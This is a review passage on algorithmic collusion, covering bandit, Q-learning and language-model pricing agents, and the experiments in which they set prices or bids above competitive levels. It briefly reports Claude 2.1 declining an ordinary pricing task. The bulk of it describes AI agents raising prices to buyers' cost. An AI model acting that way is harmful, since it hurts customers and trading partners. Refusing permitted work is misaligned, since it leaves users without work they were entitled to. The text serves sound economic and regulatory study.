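Some of the agents that charged high prices in these experiments, such as Waltman and Kaymak's simplest ones, could not have punished anyone and may simply have learned badly. Later work explains how such failures arise and why more experience does not always correct them. It also describes a pair of programs that keep prices high even though each is doing about as well as it can.

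### Price tests that coincide

Many sellers set prices as if they had no competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites an estimate from Amazon that only 2.4 per cent of sellers used pricing algorithms that considered competitors' prices. An agent that ignores rivals tries different prices, records the profit from each, and attributes any difference in profit to its own price.

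In the standard two-seller market, this is what an agent earns at the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92:

| Agent's price | Profit if the rival charges 1.47 | Profit if the rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| 1.92 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

An agent earns more at 1.47 than at 1.92, whatever its rival does. If both agents charge 1.47 and one tests 1.92, its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.118, and it correctly learns to avoid the higher price. But if the rival happens to test 1.92 in the same round, the agent's profit rises to 0.337, and it attributes the whole gain to its own price. Its share of buyers falls only from 47 to 36 per cent, whereas raising its price alone would have cut the share to 13 per cent, so buyers seem to the agent much less sensitive to price than they are.

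A single coincidence does little harm, because later tests correct it. If both agents use the two prices equally often, 1.92 looks better on average only when they charge the same price in more than about 69 per cent of rounds. Unconnected programs would seem unlikely to match that often.

Hansen and colleagues show that they can. Their agents use a bandit algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives every price a score and charges the price with the highest one. In its basic form, the score of price $k$ in round $t$ is

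$$\bar{\pi}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}_k$ is the average profit that the price has earned so far and $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has charged it. The second term is large for prices that the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps going back to them. Apart from breaking ties, the algorithm involves no randomness.

Hansen and colleagues proved that, with two possible prices and no random variation in demand, the two agents choose the same price as each other in every round from the third on. Each agent spends the first two rounds trying each price once. If both try them in the same order, both record 0.223 for the low price and 0.337 for the high one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.368 for the low price and 0.118 for the high one. Either way, the agents have identical records and follow the same rule, so their later choices always match.

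From then on, neither agent sees what happens when only one of them changes its price. Average profit approaches 0.337 at the high price and 0.223 at the low price, even if the low price looked more profitable in the first two rounds. The share of rounds in which the agents charge the low price falls to zero. Later work extended this result to all symmetric deterministic bandit algorithms, according to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026).

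Random changes in demand give the agents different records and can break the pattern. Hansen and colleagues varied the size of these changes in simulations with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. With the largest changes, the median price after 2 million rounds was 0.47, and the two agents' prices were within a cent of each other in 3 per cent of simulations. With the smallest changes, the median price was 0.75, and prices were that close in 69 per cent of simulations.

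Hansen and colleagues then replaced UCB with an algorithm that tests a random price in 1 per cent of rounds and otherwise charges the price with the best average profit. These agents also ignored their rivals, but their prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. So in this market, ignoring the rival raised prices only when the tests coincided.

Random price experiments may not always prevent high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* studies sellers that estimate demand with a flawed model and then charge the price that is optimal under that model. Even when the sellers experiment independently, their prices become correlated once they act on their estimates, and those prices end up above the competitive level.

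The owners of such agents may see nothing wrong. At a common price of 0.75 in Hansen and colleagues' market, each seller earns about 0.19 a round, compared with 0.14 under competition. A seller that understood the market could earn 0.24 by undercutting, but the agent's records don't show this. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified", that is, from choosing software that ignores competitors.

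Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in price records for 830 Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. For products with steadier demand, the prices of the top two sellers tended to be more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but the data cannot show that coinciding tests raised the prices, because the researchers did not know which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were, and they had to estimate the variation in demand from the number of new reviews.

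### Estimates that move together

Agents' choices can also become synchronized when they test prices entirely at random. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learning agents without memory in a simple investment game. Two players have two dollars each and decide whether to put them into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and then split equally. With $g$ = 1.8, both receive 3.60 if both invest and 2.00 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor receives 1.80 and the other player 3.80.

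A player always does better individually by keeping the money, just as a seller does by charging the low price. Yet when $g$ was large, the agents invested most of the time, except for short spells when both kept their money.

While both agents invest, each occasionally tries keeping its money and receives 3.80, so its estimate for keeping rises until it exceeds its estimate for investing. When one agent switches to keeping, the other receives only 1.80 for investing, so its estimate for investing drops quickly and it switches too. Each agent then receives 2.00, and its estimate for keeping falls because it updates that estimate in almost every round. The agents rarely try investing, so their estimates for investing still mostly reflect the period when both invested. The estimates for keeping soon fall below those for investing, and both agents invest again.

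Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". In a market it would look like a price war followed by a truce, and they argue that the outcome is indistinguishable from that of a cartel whose members punish each other but monitor each other imperfectly. But these agents cannot be following a punishment strategy, because they do not remember each other's actions.

For agents that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza derived how much exploration prevents the cycle. They treated learning as continuous rather than as a series of rounds. The cycle can persist only if the probability of a random choice is below

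$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is about 67 per cent when $g$ = 1.8. Below that level, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Researchers usually set exploration at 10 per cent or less, so agents with typical settings are well within the range where the cycle can occur.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hansen and colleagues, whose random testers stayed competitive with far less exploration. The two studies use different games and different learning methods. Hansen and colleagues' random testers average all past profits, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent ones. Neither study shows which difference matters.

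The cycle depends on the agents updating one estimate much faster than the other. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if one action is best for an agent regardless of what others do, the agent learns to take it when it updates all its estimates at the same rate. An agent can update them at the same rate if it can work out, after each round, what every other action would have earned.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, show how much this affects prices. Their two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, and buyers pay up to 10. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reach. The agents have no memory and care only about the current round's profit, so retaliation is impossible. Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of three ways of learning.

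| Estimates the agent updates after each round | Median final price | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one for the price it charged | 8.34 | 5.06 and 10.00 |
| All of them, knowing demand and the rival's price | 2.13 | 2.13 and 2.13 |
| Those it can correct by knowing that buyers buy less at higher prices | 2.13 | 2.03 and 3.84 |

The agents start by estimating that each price will earn between 10 and 20, although even a monopolist could earn only 8. Every price therefore earns less than its estimate at first, so the agent lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. This continues until both agents happen to charge the same price and each agent's half of the profit is at least as high as its estimates for all other prices. Half the profit is larger at a high price, so a match at a high price is more likely to end the search.

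In one simulation, the agents matched prices 22 times before settling at 8.89, where each earned about 3.45 a round. Either could have earned about 6.79 by cutting its price by ten cents and taking the whole market, but neither discovered this because they had stopped exploring.

The third method in the table needs very little information. If an agent sells half a unit at one price, it would have sold no more than that at a higher price, so it can lower any estimate that implies otherwise. Lowering these estimates removed nearly all of the price increase and made learning much faster.

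In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker and colleagues found that prices fell only slightly when agents explored at random for twice as long as learning had originally taken. More competition was more effective, and with five sellers, prices rarely settled above the competitive level. They also reproduced Waltman and Kaymak's results and found that those too depended on how agents updated their estimates.

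The same paper is relevant to the dispute about Calvano and colleagues' agents. Agents that remembered past prices and cared about the future charged more than the competitive price even when they updated all their estimates, though less than when they updated only one. Asker and colleagues compare these results with those of agents that had no memory and conclude that a significant part of the price increase was unrelated to punishment. Retaliation and faulty learning can therefore both raise prices in the same market, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

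Asker and colleagues doubt that firms would use agents that learn only from the price they charged, because even an unsophisticated shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price can guess what would happen at others. They expect real programs to fall between the extremes. The exact method requires a good model of demand, which few sellers have, but almost any seller could use the simpler rule.

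### A learner and a rival that never reacts

In the markets described so far, at least one seller could have earned more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues expected owners to replace agents that missed such profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which that reasoning fails. The paper contains the proof by five computer scientists that Quanta Magazine reported.

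The proof relies on regret, the measure that Exp3 keeps low in den Boer and colleagues' test. If the agent charged $p_t$ in round $t$ while its rival charged $r_t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(p, r_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(p_t, r_t)$$

where $\pi(p, r)$ is the profit from charging $p$ when the rival charges $r$. The first sum is the profit from the best single price. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks to zero or below over time, whatever the rival does.

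Swap regret is a stricter test. It allows a different replacement for each price the agent used:

$$\max_{\sigma} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(\sigma(p_t), r_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi(p_t, r_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule such as "whenever you charged 1.60, charge 1.47 instead". A no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees that even the best such rule would have added almost nothing to profit per round.

An agent can have swap regret even when it has no regret. Suppose that in the standard market a rival alternates between 1.92 and 1.47, and the agent charges 1.66 when the rival charges 1.92 and 1.60 when the rival charges 1.47. The agent earns 0.311 on average, while the best single price would have earned about 0.308, so it has no regret. But replacing 1.60 with 1.47 would have raised its profit in those rounds from 0.210 to 0.223, so it has swap regret.

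Earlier work by Hartline, Long and Zhang and by Chassang and Ortner had shown that average prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret. Having no swap regret therefore looked like a reasonable standard of competitive behaviour. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller meets that standard.

In their main model, two sellers offer identical products at no cost to themselves, and the cheaper one gets all the buyers. A fixed number of buyers will pay any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Sellers choose from $k$ evenly spaced prices, and the competitive price is at most $2/k$, which is close to zero when $k$ is large. In each round, each seller can see the probabilities with which the other chose its price.

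One seller, the learner, can use any no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, can use any method that earns it at least as much as choosing prices uniformly at random. The theorem states that, over many rounds, the average price and both sellers' profits stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly level, however large $k$ is. The fractions in the proof are tiny; the optimiser's guaranteed profit, for example, is just under 1 per cent of monopoly revenue.

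Actual prices are much higher than that. For example, suppose the optimiser prices at random and there are so many possible prices that ties hardly ever occur. If the learner charges $p$, the optimiser's price is higher with probability $1-p$, and the learner makes the sale. Its average profit is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a price of 0.50, so the learner settles near 0.50 and earns 0.25 a round. The optimiser sells whenever it draws a lower price and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

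The learner stays at 0.50 because charging less would win only a few more sales, not enough to make up for earning less in the many rounds when the optimiser's price is high. It faces no retaliation, because the optimiser draws its prices from the same distribution whatever the learner does.

The optimiser can earn more by choosing that distribution carefully. Suppose the optimiser's price exceeds $p$ with probability $0.37/p$ for every $p$ between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner sells in the 37 per cent of rounds when the optimiser charges the maximum, and the optimiser sells in the rest. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution for lists of up to 200 prices and found that each seller earned about 0.37 when the list was long,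 so buyers paid about 0.74 on average.

At this point the optimiser could earn almost 1 by charging slightly less than the learner in every round, but not for long, because the learner's algorithm would lower its price in response and the two would undercut each other until prices were close to cost. One could call this response a threat, which is a fair challenge to the paper's title, although the learner is only moving to the price that earns the most. A rule against that would also prohibit ordinary competition.

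If the learner has no swap regret and the optimiser uses its best fixed distribution, the two algorithms are approximately in Nash equilibrium. Neither owner could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats, so the high prices do not result from a failure to optimise.

The optimiser has swap regret, because undercutting the prices that the learner actually charged would have earned it more. If it had no swap regret, prices would have converged to the competitive level. The optimiser therefore seems to fit Hartline's category of a single seller that behaves non-competitively without colluding.

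The theorem covers only two sellers and a fixed number of buyers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend it to logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price, but those buyers still cannot leave the market, whereas buyers in Calvano and colleagues' experiments can. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use one of several common no-regret algorithms that respond to the rival's average past behaviour.

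### Traders that give up on bold trades

Faulty learning can also reduce competition in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning agents that know what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to trade. As they buy more of an undervalued asset, its price rises and they earn less per unit. They would earn more together if they all traded cautiously, but each has an incentive to trade more.

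Other traders buy and sell at random, which adds noise to the price. Some investors respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. When there are many of these investors and little random trading, the price reveals a lot about how heavily the agents have traded. Dou and colleagues found that how the agents came to trade cautiously depended on these two conditions.

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
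|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of more noise | Weakens collusion | Strengthens collusion |
| Effect of caring more about future profits | Strengthens collusion | Almost none |

Price triggers are a form of retaliation. Each agent remembers the last round's price and the asset's value, so it can tell roughly whether the others traded heavily. The agents learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one. With low noise, they capture about 75 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make.

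Dou and colleagues disturbed the price in markets where the agents had finished learning. Small disturbances had no effect on average, while larger ones set off about two rounds of heavy trading. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the extra profit fell to zero. The agents therefore needed to remember that price to keep competition low, which is good evidence that retaliation mattered.

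Over-pruning involves no retaliation. When random traders happen to buy at the same time as an agent, they push up the price and the agent can make a large loss. The agent then sharply lowers its estimate for that trade and stops making it, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. When random traders happen to sell instead, the agent makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it repeats the trade and the results correct the error.

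Luck affects the profits from large trades most, so agents give up on these trades too often. An agent that did this alone would lose profit, but when all the agents do it, each benefits from the others' smaller trades, and together they earn more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to collusion through price triggers, which they attribute to "artificial intelligence".

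In the standard settings, random exploration alone led each agent to try each possible trade more than a million times on average. But with a learning rate of 0.01, the latest 100 trials of a trade account for about 63 per cent of its estimate, so most of the earlier trials barely affect it.

In Hansen and colleagues' pricing experiments, noise has the opposite effect. It lowers prices by stopping sellers' tests from coinciding, so whether an unpredictable market protects buyers depends on how the agents learn. The trading results took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to emerge. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first, but the results would carry over only if the agents behaved in the real market as they did in training.

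In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" for behaviour without agreement, communication or intent. His objection has some support in the case of over-pruning. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that even Calvano and colleagues, who accept that algorithms can collude, might not count it as collusion. But both mechanisms have much the same effects on the market. They make trading more expensive for others, and prices reflect the asset's value less accurately.

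### Harm without a threat to find

The sellers in Hansen et al., the memoryless agents in Asker et al. and the over-pruning traders have no reward-punishment scheme, so they do not collude under Harrington's definition. An investigator who searched their programs for such a scheme would not find one, even though their customers or trading partners are worse off.

Forcing an agent to cut its price and watching how the others respond would not reliably show whether they are colluding either. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents can follow each other into competing for a while and then return to cooperating, which looks like punishment and forgiveness even though they have no memory. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' optimiser would not respond to a price cut, yet buyers in that market pay about 0.74 instead of almost nothing.

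One could keep the narrow definition of collusion and treat these cases as a separate problem, which is useful because the remedies differ. A ban on retaliation would not affect Asker and colleagues' memoryless agents, but teaching those agents that buyers buy less at higher prices lowered the median price from 8.34 to 2.13.

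## Language-model agents that set high prices

Language models don't need sales data to predict that buyers buy less at higher prices. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 pricing agents 40 times, before any trading, whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and they said yes every time. When Asker and colleagues built a similar fact into their Q-learning agents, nearly all of the price increase disappeared. But pairs of GPT-4 agents still settled well above the competitive price within 300 rounds.

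### What an agent reads and writes

Fish and colleagues first tested whether language models could set prices at all by having each of five models act as a lone seller in three runs. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three runs. Claude 2.1 did not finish two of its runs because it declined the task, in one case citing a concern about manipulating prices. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and put two agents in the logit market from the Q-learning experiments.

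In every round, each agent receives a new prompt with the owner's instructions, the cost of a unit, and the most that any customer would pay ($4.51 when a unit costs $1). The prompt also lists both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with the agent's own sales and profit, and includes two short files, one for plans and one for insights, that the agent wrote in the previous round. The agent then writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price.

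The files serve as memory, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In a further test with lone sellers, all 12 agents that kept their files found the monopoly price, but only 6 of 12 did when the experimenters wiped both files after every round.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula, the fact that the competitor is also a program, and the number of rounds, so no agent knows when the last round will come. The agents cannot send each other messages. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, because a language model might behave differently when the same market is described in different units. The figures below are converted back to a cost of 1.

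A sample prompt in the paper shows how quickly two sellers can converge. These are the prices from its first nine rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Competitor | 3.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.80 |

After nine rounds, both charged 1.80, about where Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents ended up after hundreds of thousands.

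### A few lines of instruction

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. Both tell the agent that its top priority is to maximise the user's long-run profit and that it should explore many pricing strategies. The profitability text (P1 in the paper) also tells it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting text (P2) instead allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither text mentions how a competitor might react to a price cut, and neither suggests punishing price cuts or avoiding a price war.

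Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each text and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting text, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.55. With the profitability text, prices were much higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and combined profits were close to the monopoly level.

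Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In the runs with a cost of 1, the average price was 1.73 with the profitability text and 1.40 with the undercutting text. Changing a few lines of the prompt therefore moved the average price by almost three quarters of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only the profitability text reliably raised prices. Across all 42 runs, 76 per cent of those with the profitability text ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent of those with the undercutting text. The average price in the undercutting runs was slightly below the competitive price.

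The undercutting text probably works by changing what the agent tries rather than by giving it new information, since agents with either text correctly answered the question about lower prices. An owner would have trouble predicting this effect because both texts read like ordinary business advice. Asking the model does not help either, since ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that its pricing help would not lead them to collude.

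### Rewriting an agent's plans

Unlike a Q-learning agent, an LLM pricing agent leaves a written record of its reasons, but the record may not explain the price. In the response that set the ninth price in the sample above, the agent wrote that the ideal price was 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor's. The price it chose was only 0.05 below the competitor's latest price.

Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They compared the meaning of each with reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war, and 221 were closer to the ones about avoiding it. About 60 per cent of those 221 came from agents with the profitability text, although these agents wrote slightly under half of all the sentences. So the agents that charged more also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. This could be only a difference in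 writing style, with no effect on the price.

The experimenters used a method they call implantation. They rewound a finished run to the start of a round from 2 to 13 and replaced one agent's plans and insights with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They left the market history unchanged. The model then set a price, which they compared with the price from the original run. Three such sentences, tried on both agents at 12 points in each of the 42 runs, gave 3,024 comparisons. Four sentences in favour of undercutting gave another 4,032.

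| Sentence implanted | Average change in price | With the profitability text | With the undercutting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

In the first row, the agent lost all its notes when it received the new sentence, and that loss alone could have raised the price. But the agents in the second row also lost their notes, and their prices fell, so the content of a plan does affect the next price. Researchers who study human managers can't run this test because they can't have a manager repeat a past decision with different thoughts.

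The effect is small, though, since a rise of 0.039 is about 9 per cent of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. The effect might grow over many rounds as the competitor follows and the agent writes new plans, but the experiment measured only one price after each implant. The implants were also confined to the first 13 rounds, whereas the high prices that need explaining come from rounds 251 to 300.

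Sentences about price wars are also rare, at fewer than 3 in 1,000. Fish and colleagues argue that the profitability text makes agents avoid price wars even when their plans do not mention them, which would explain why the implant changed those agents' prices less. That is plausible, but the implant may instead have had less effect because their prices were already higher, so there was less to gain from raising them further. The implants show that writing about price wars can raise prices, and concern about price wars is probably one of several reasons why the agents charge what they do.

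### How agents answer a rival's price

A plan to avoid a price war makes sense only if the competitor would start one. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of retaliation in the prices from round 101 onwards, using the regression

$$p_t = c + \gamma\, p_{t-1} + \delta\, r_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's price in round $t$, and $p_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its own and its rival's price in the round before. The constant $c$ differs for each agent in each run, so the regression does not mistake a pair with generally high prices for a pair that react to each other. A positive $\delta$ means that the agent tends to lower its price after the rival has lowered its own, and to raise it after an increase. A larger $\gamma$ means that such a response fades more slowly.

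Garra ran the same regression on the DeepSeek agents:

| Agents | Own last price ($\gamma$) | Rival's last price ($\delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profitability text | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profitability text | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting text | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The GPT-4 results fit a reward-punishment scheme. Agents respond more strongly to a rival's price cut with the text that produces higher prices, but the response is very mild. If a rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one round, an agent with the profitability text lowers its own by about 0.01 in the next round and 0.005 in the one after. In Calvano and colleagues' typical case, a Q-learning agent answered a cut of 0.20 with a cut of 0.24.

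If both agents charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, the market's demand formula implies that the agent that cuts its price earns an extra 0.028 in that round. The estimated response costs it about 0.011 over all later rounds, so the cut is profitable. The regression averages over many small price movements, and GPT-4 agents might respond much more strongly to a large, obvious cut. Still, the measured retaliation is too weak to explain the high prices by itself.

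The DeepSeek results further weaken the link between how strongly agents respond to rivals and how much they charge. DeepSeek agents with the undercutting text responded more to their rivals but charged less. Responses from DeepSeek agents also fade so slowly that the same calculation suggests a one-round price cut against one with the profitability text would probably lose money. Yet DeepSeek agents charged less than GPT-4 agents overall, so a stronger measured response does not go with higher prices across models. Garra notes that DeepSeek agents settled early, so the later rounds mostly record prices that had stopped moving.

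A regression of this kind also cannot show that one agent's price caused the other's. Both agents read the same price history, and their prices may move in the same direction for the same reason. An experimenter could test for causation by forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, or by changing what the agents can see.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, did the second of these. With prompts and a price history like those of Fish and colleagues, their agents charged close to the monopoly price in the logit market. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, as did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, but this is better evidence that seeing the rival's prices matters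 than the regression is.

It is less clear why seeing a rival's price matters. An agent that cannot see it can still detect a fall in its own sales, so hiding the price does not rule out retaliation. The part of the price increase that remained when prices were hidden might come from delayed retaliation or from something else. Bichler and colleagues found that when rival prices were visible, the agents' plans often mentioned avoiding price wars, but they warn that such text gives no direct access to the model's computation.

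### Changes to the market, the task and the model

High prices survived every variation that Fish and colleagues tried in the pricing market, but some of the variations were gentler than they sound.

To add noise, they randomly raised or lowered the appeal of buying from neither seller by 0.05 and told the agents that market conditions kept changing. Prices stayed above the competitive level with both texts. At a price of 1.70, however, this noise changes a seller's sales by less than 3 per cent, far less than real demand usually varies, so an agent could still interpret its results easily.

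In another version, one seller's product had a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. Both sellers again charged more than the competitive price for their product, and the seller of the better product charged more and earned more. The profitability text still led to higher prices than the undercutting text, but with 12 runs per text the difference was only marginally significant.

Fish and colleagues also tested an agent with the profitability text against one with the undercutting text. Both charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profitability text charged more and earned less than its rival, and it charged less than it would have against an agent with the same text. An owner who compared results would therefore have some reason to prefer the undercutting text, at least if the competitor's agent kept its price high. In a 2025 talk, they reported that high prices also occurred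 when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning agent.

In theory, sellers that care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting text to tell agents to seek profit over many rounds but to value earlier profit more than later profit. The average price hardly changed. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future even while giving later profit less weight.

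This is consistent with the theory, because a seller can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to keep prices high, and the instruction did not specify how impatient the agents should be. Language-model agents have therefore not yet faced a test like the one in which Q-learning agents lowered their prices at low discount factors.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs, set to high reasoning effort. They again did 21 runs, using only the profitability text. The table compares the averages they report.

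| Agents | Price | Profit per round | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text | 1.69 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text preferring early profit | 1.69 | 0.283 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability text | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 0.337 | 1 |

Better reasoning did not bring prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.2 agents earned less than GPT-4 agents given the same text. They also earned less than GPT-4 agents given the undercutting text, despite charging more. If every GPT-5.2 agent had charged 1.79, each would have earned about 0.325. They actually earned 0.272 on average, so prices must have differed a lot, either between runs or between the two sellers in a run. The sellers captured less than half of the extra profit available above the competitive level.

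### Bidding too low

The same kind of agent can also restrict competition when it is a buyer. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders both value an item at $10, each has a reason to outbid the other until both offer about $10 and neither profits. Banchio and Skrzypacz had shown that Q-learning agents can learn to bid less than this when they meet repeatedly in the same auction.

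Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents two otherwise identical versions of the instructions for bidding in auctions. One version reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments and thus higher profits when they win, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true. After each auction, the winner learned how low it could have bid and still won.

With the one-sentence reminder about lower payments, agents often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 11.5 per cent of that value per auction. With the reminder about winning, they bid close to the full value and earned 0.6 per cent. Two bidders that both offered almost nothing and won equally often would each earn 50 per cent, so even the first group earned less than a quarter of what full collusion would bring. There were 12 runs with each reminder.

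### The same market in English and Portuguese

If wording matters this much, the language of the instructions might too. Neves and Bussmann (2026) tested this at Brazil's competition authority in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, published in *Stanford Computational Antitrust*. They compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted in English and Portuguese, with Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, prompted only in Portuguese.

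The market has two sellers with a unit cost of 2. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $1400 - 200p + 100r$ units. Each seller earns 3,200 a round at the competitive price of 6 and 3,600 at the monopoly price of 8. The agents could see the previous 20 rounds and revised their strategies every 20 rounds. One version gave them neutral instructions, and the other added a sentence encouraging them to explore prices actively to obtain more profit. The profit gains below are calculated from the average profits reported in the study.

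| Model and language | Instructions | Median prices of the two sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | Neutral | 6.80 and 6.20 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.10 and 7.00 | 0.74 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.49 and 7.36 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, English | Explore actively | 7.30 and 7.30 | 0.43 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Explore actively | 8.30 and 8.30 | 0.89 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Explore actively | 7.01 and 8.90 | 0.28 |

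All the median prices are above 6, which Neves and Bussmann interpret as tacit collusion. The evidence from profits is more mixed. Gemini's neutral agents in English earned slightly less than competitive sellers would have, because their prices fluctuated. When agents were instructed to explore, one Sabiá-3 agent stayed above the monopoly price in more than 90 per cent of rounds, while its rival undercut it and earned twice as much. This looks more like a misjudgment by one agent than collusion between the two.

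The effect of language is also uncertain. Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English with both sets of instructions, but Neves and Bussmann compared representative runs instead of averaging over many. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs in the same language might have differed as much. The sentence about exploring raised Gemini's prices in both languages, which agrees with Fish and colleagues' finding that small changes in instructions matter.

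In a third version, the agents could talk before setting prices. Gemini's Portuguese agents set median prices of 4.95 and 5.44, below the competitive price. This contradicts the study's conclusion that prices were supracompetitive in every scenario.

### Which objections still apply

Language models are not subject to the objection that learning takes too long. If agents set one price an hour, 300 rounds take 12.5 days, while the Q-learning agents of 2020 would need about a century. A language model's training is also not specific to one market or competitor. The model is cheap to run, and Neves and Bussmann put the cost of 400 rounds with Gemini at about 18 cents.

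Other assumptions that seemed artificial for Q-learning are more plausible for language models. The agents can name any price instead of choosing from a preset list. Fish and colleagues also point out that competing sellers could have the same model, and even the same instructions, if they used a ready-made pricing assistant from a shared platform.

Tests by Bichler and colleagues only partly answer the objection that a competitor could exploit such agents. They used prompts like Fish and colleagues' in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. In a run against Exp3, the bandit algorithm that had beaten Q-learning in den Boer and colleagues' test, the language-model agent earned 63 per cent of the combined profit. But coin betting, an algorithm that uses the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, stayed just below the agent's high price and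 took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 rounds. A firm with such an agent could therefore lose money to a well-informed competitor for some time, though not indefinitely.

It is also unclear why the agents price as they do. A market with two sellers who have constant costs and a full record of each other's prices is a standard exercise in economics textbooks, and a language model was probably trained on many discussions of how such sellers can avoid a price war. Changing the currency unit alters the numbers but leaves the exercise recognisable. If the model charges high prices because it recognises the exercise, it might behave differently in a shop with unsold stock, returns and seasonal demand. It may instead have learned a general tendency to avoid price wars from business writing, which would carry over to real shops.

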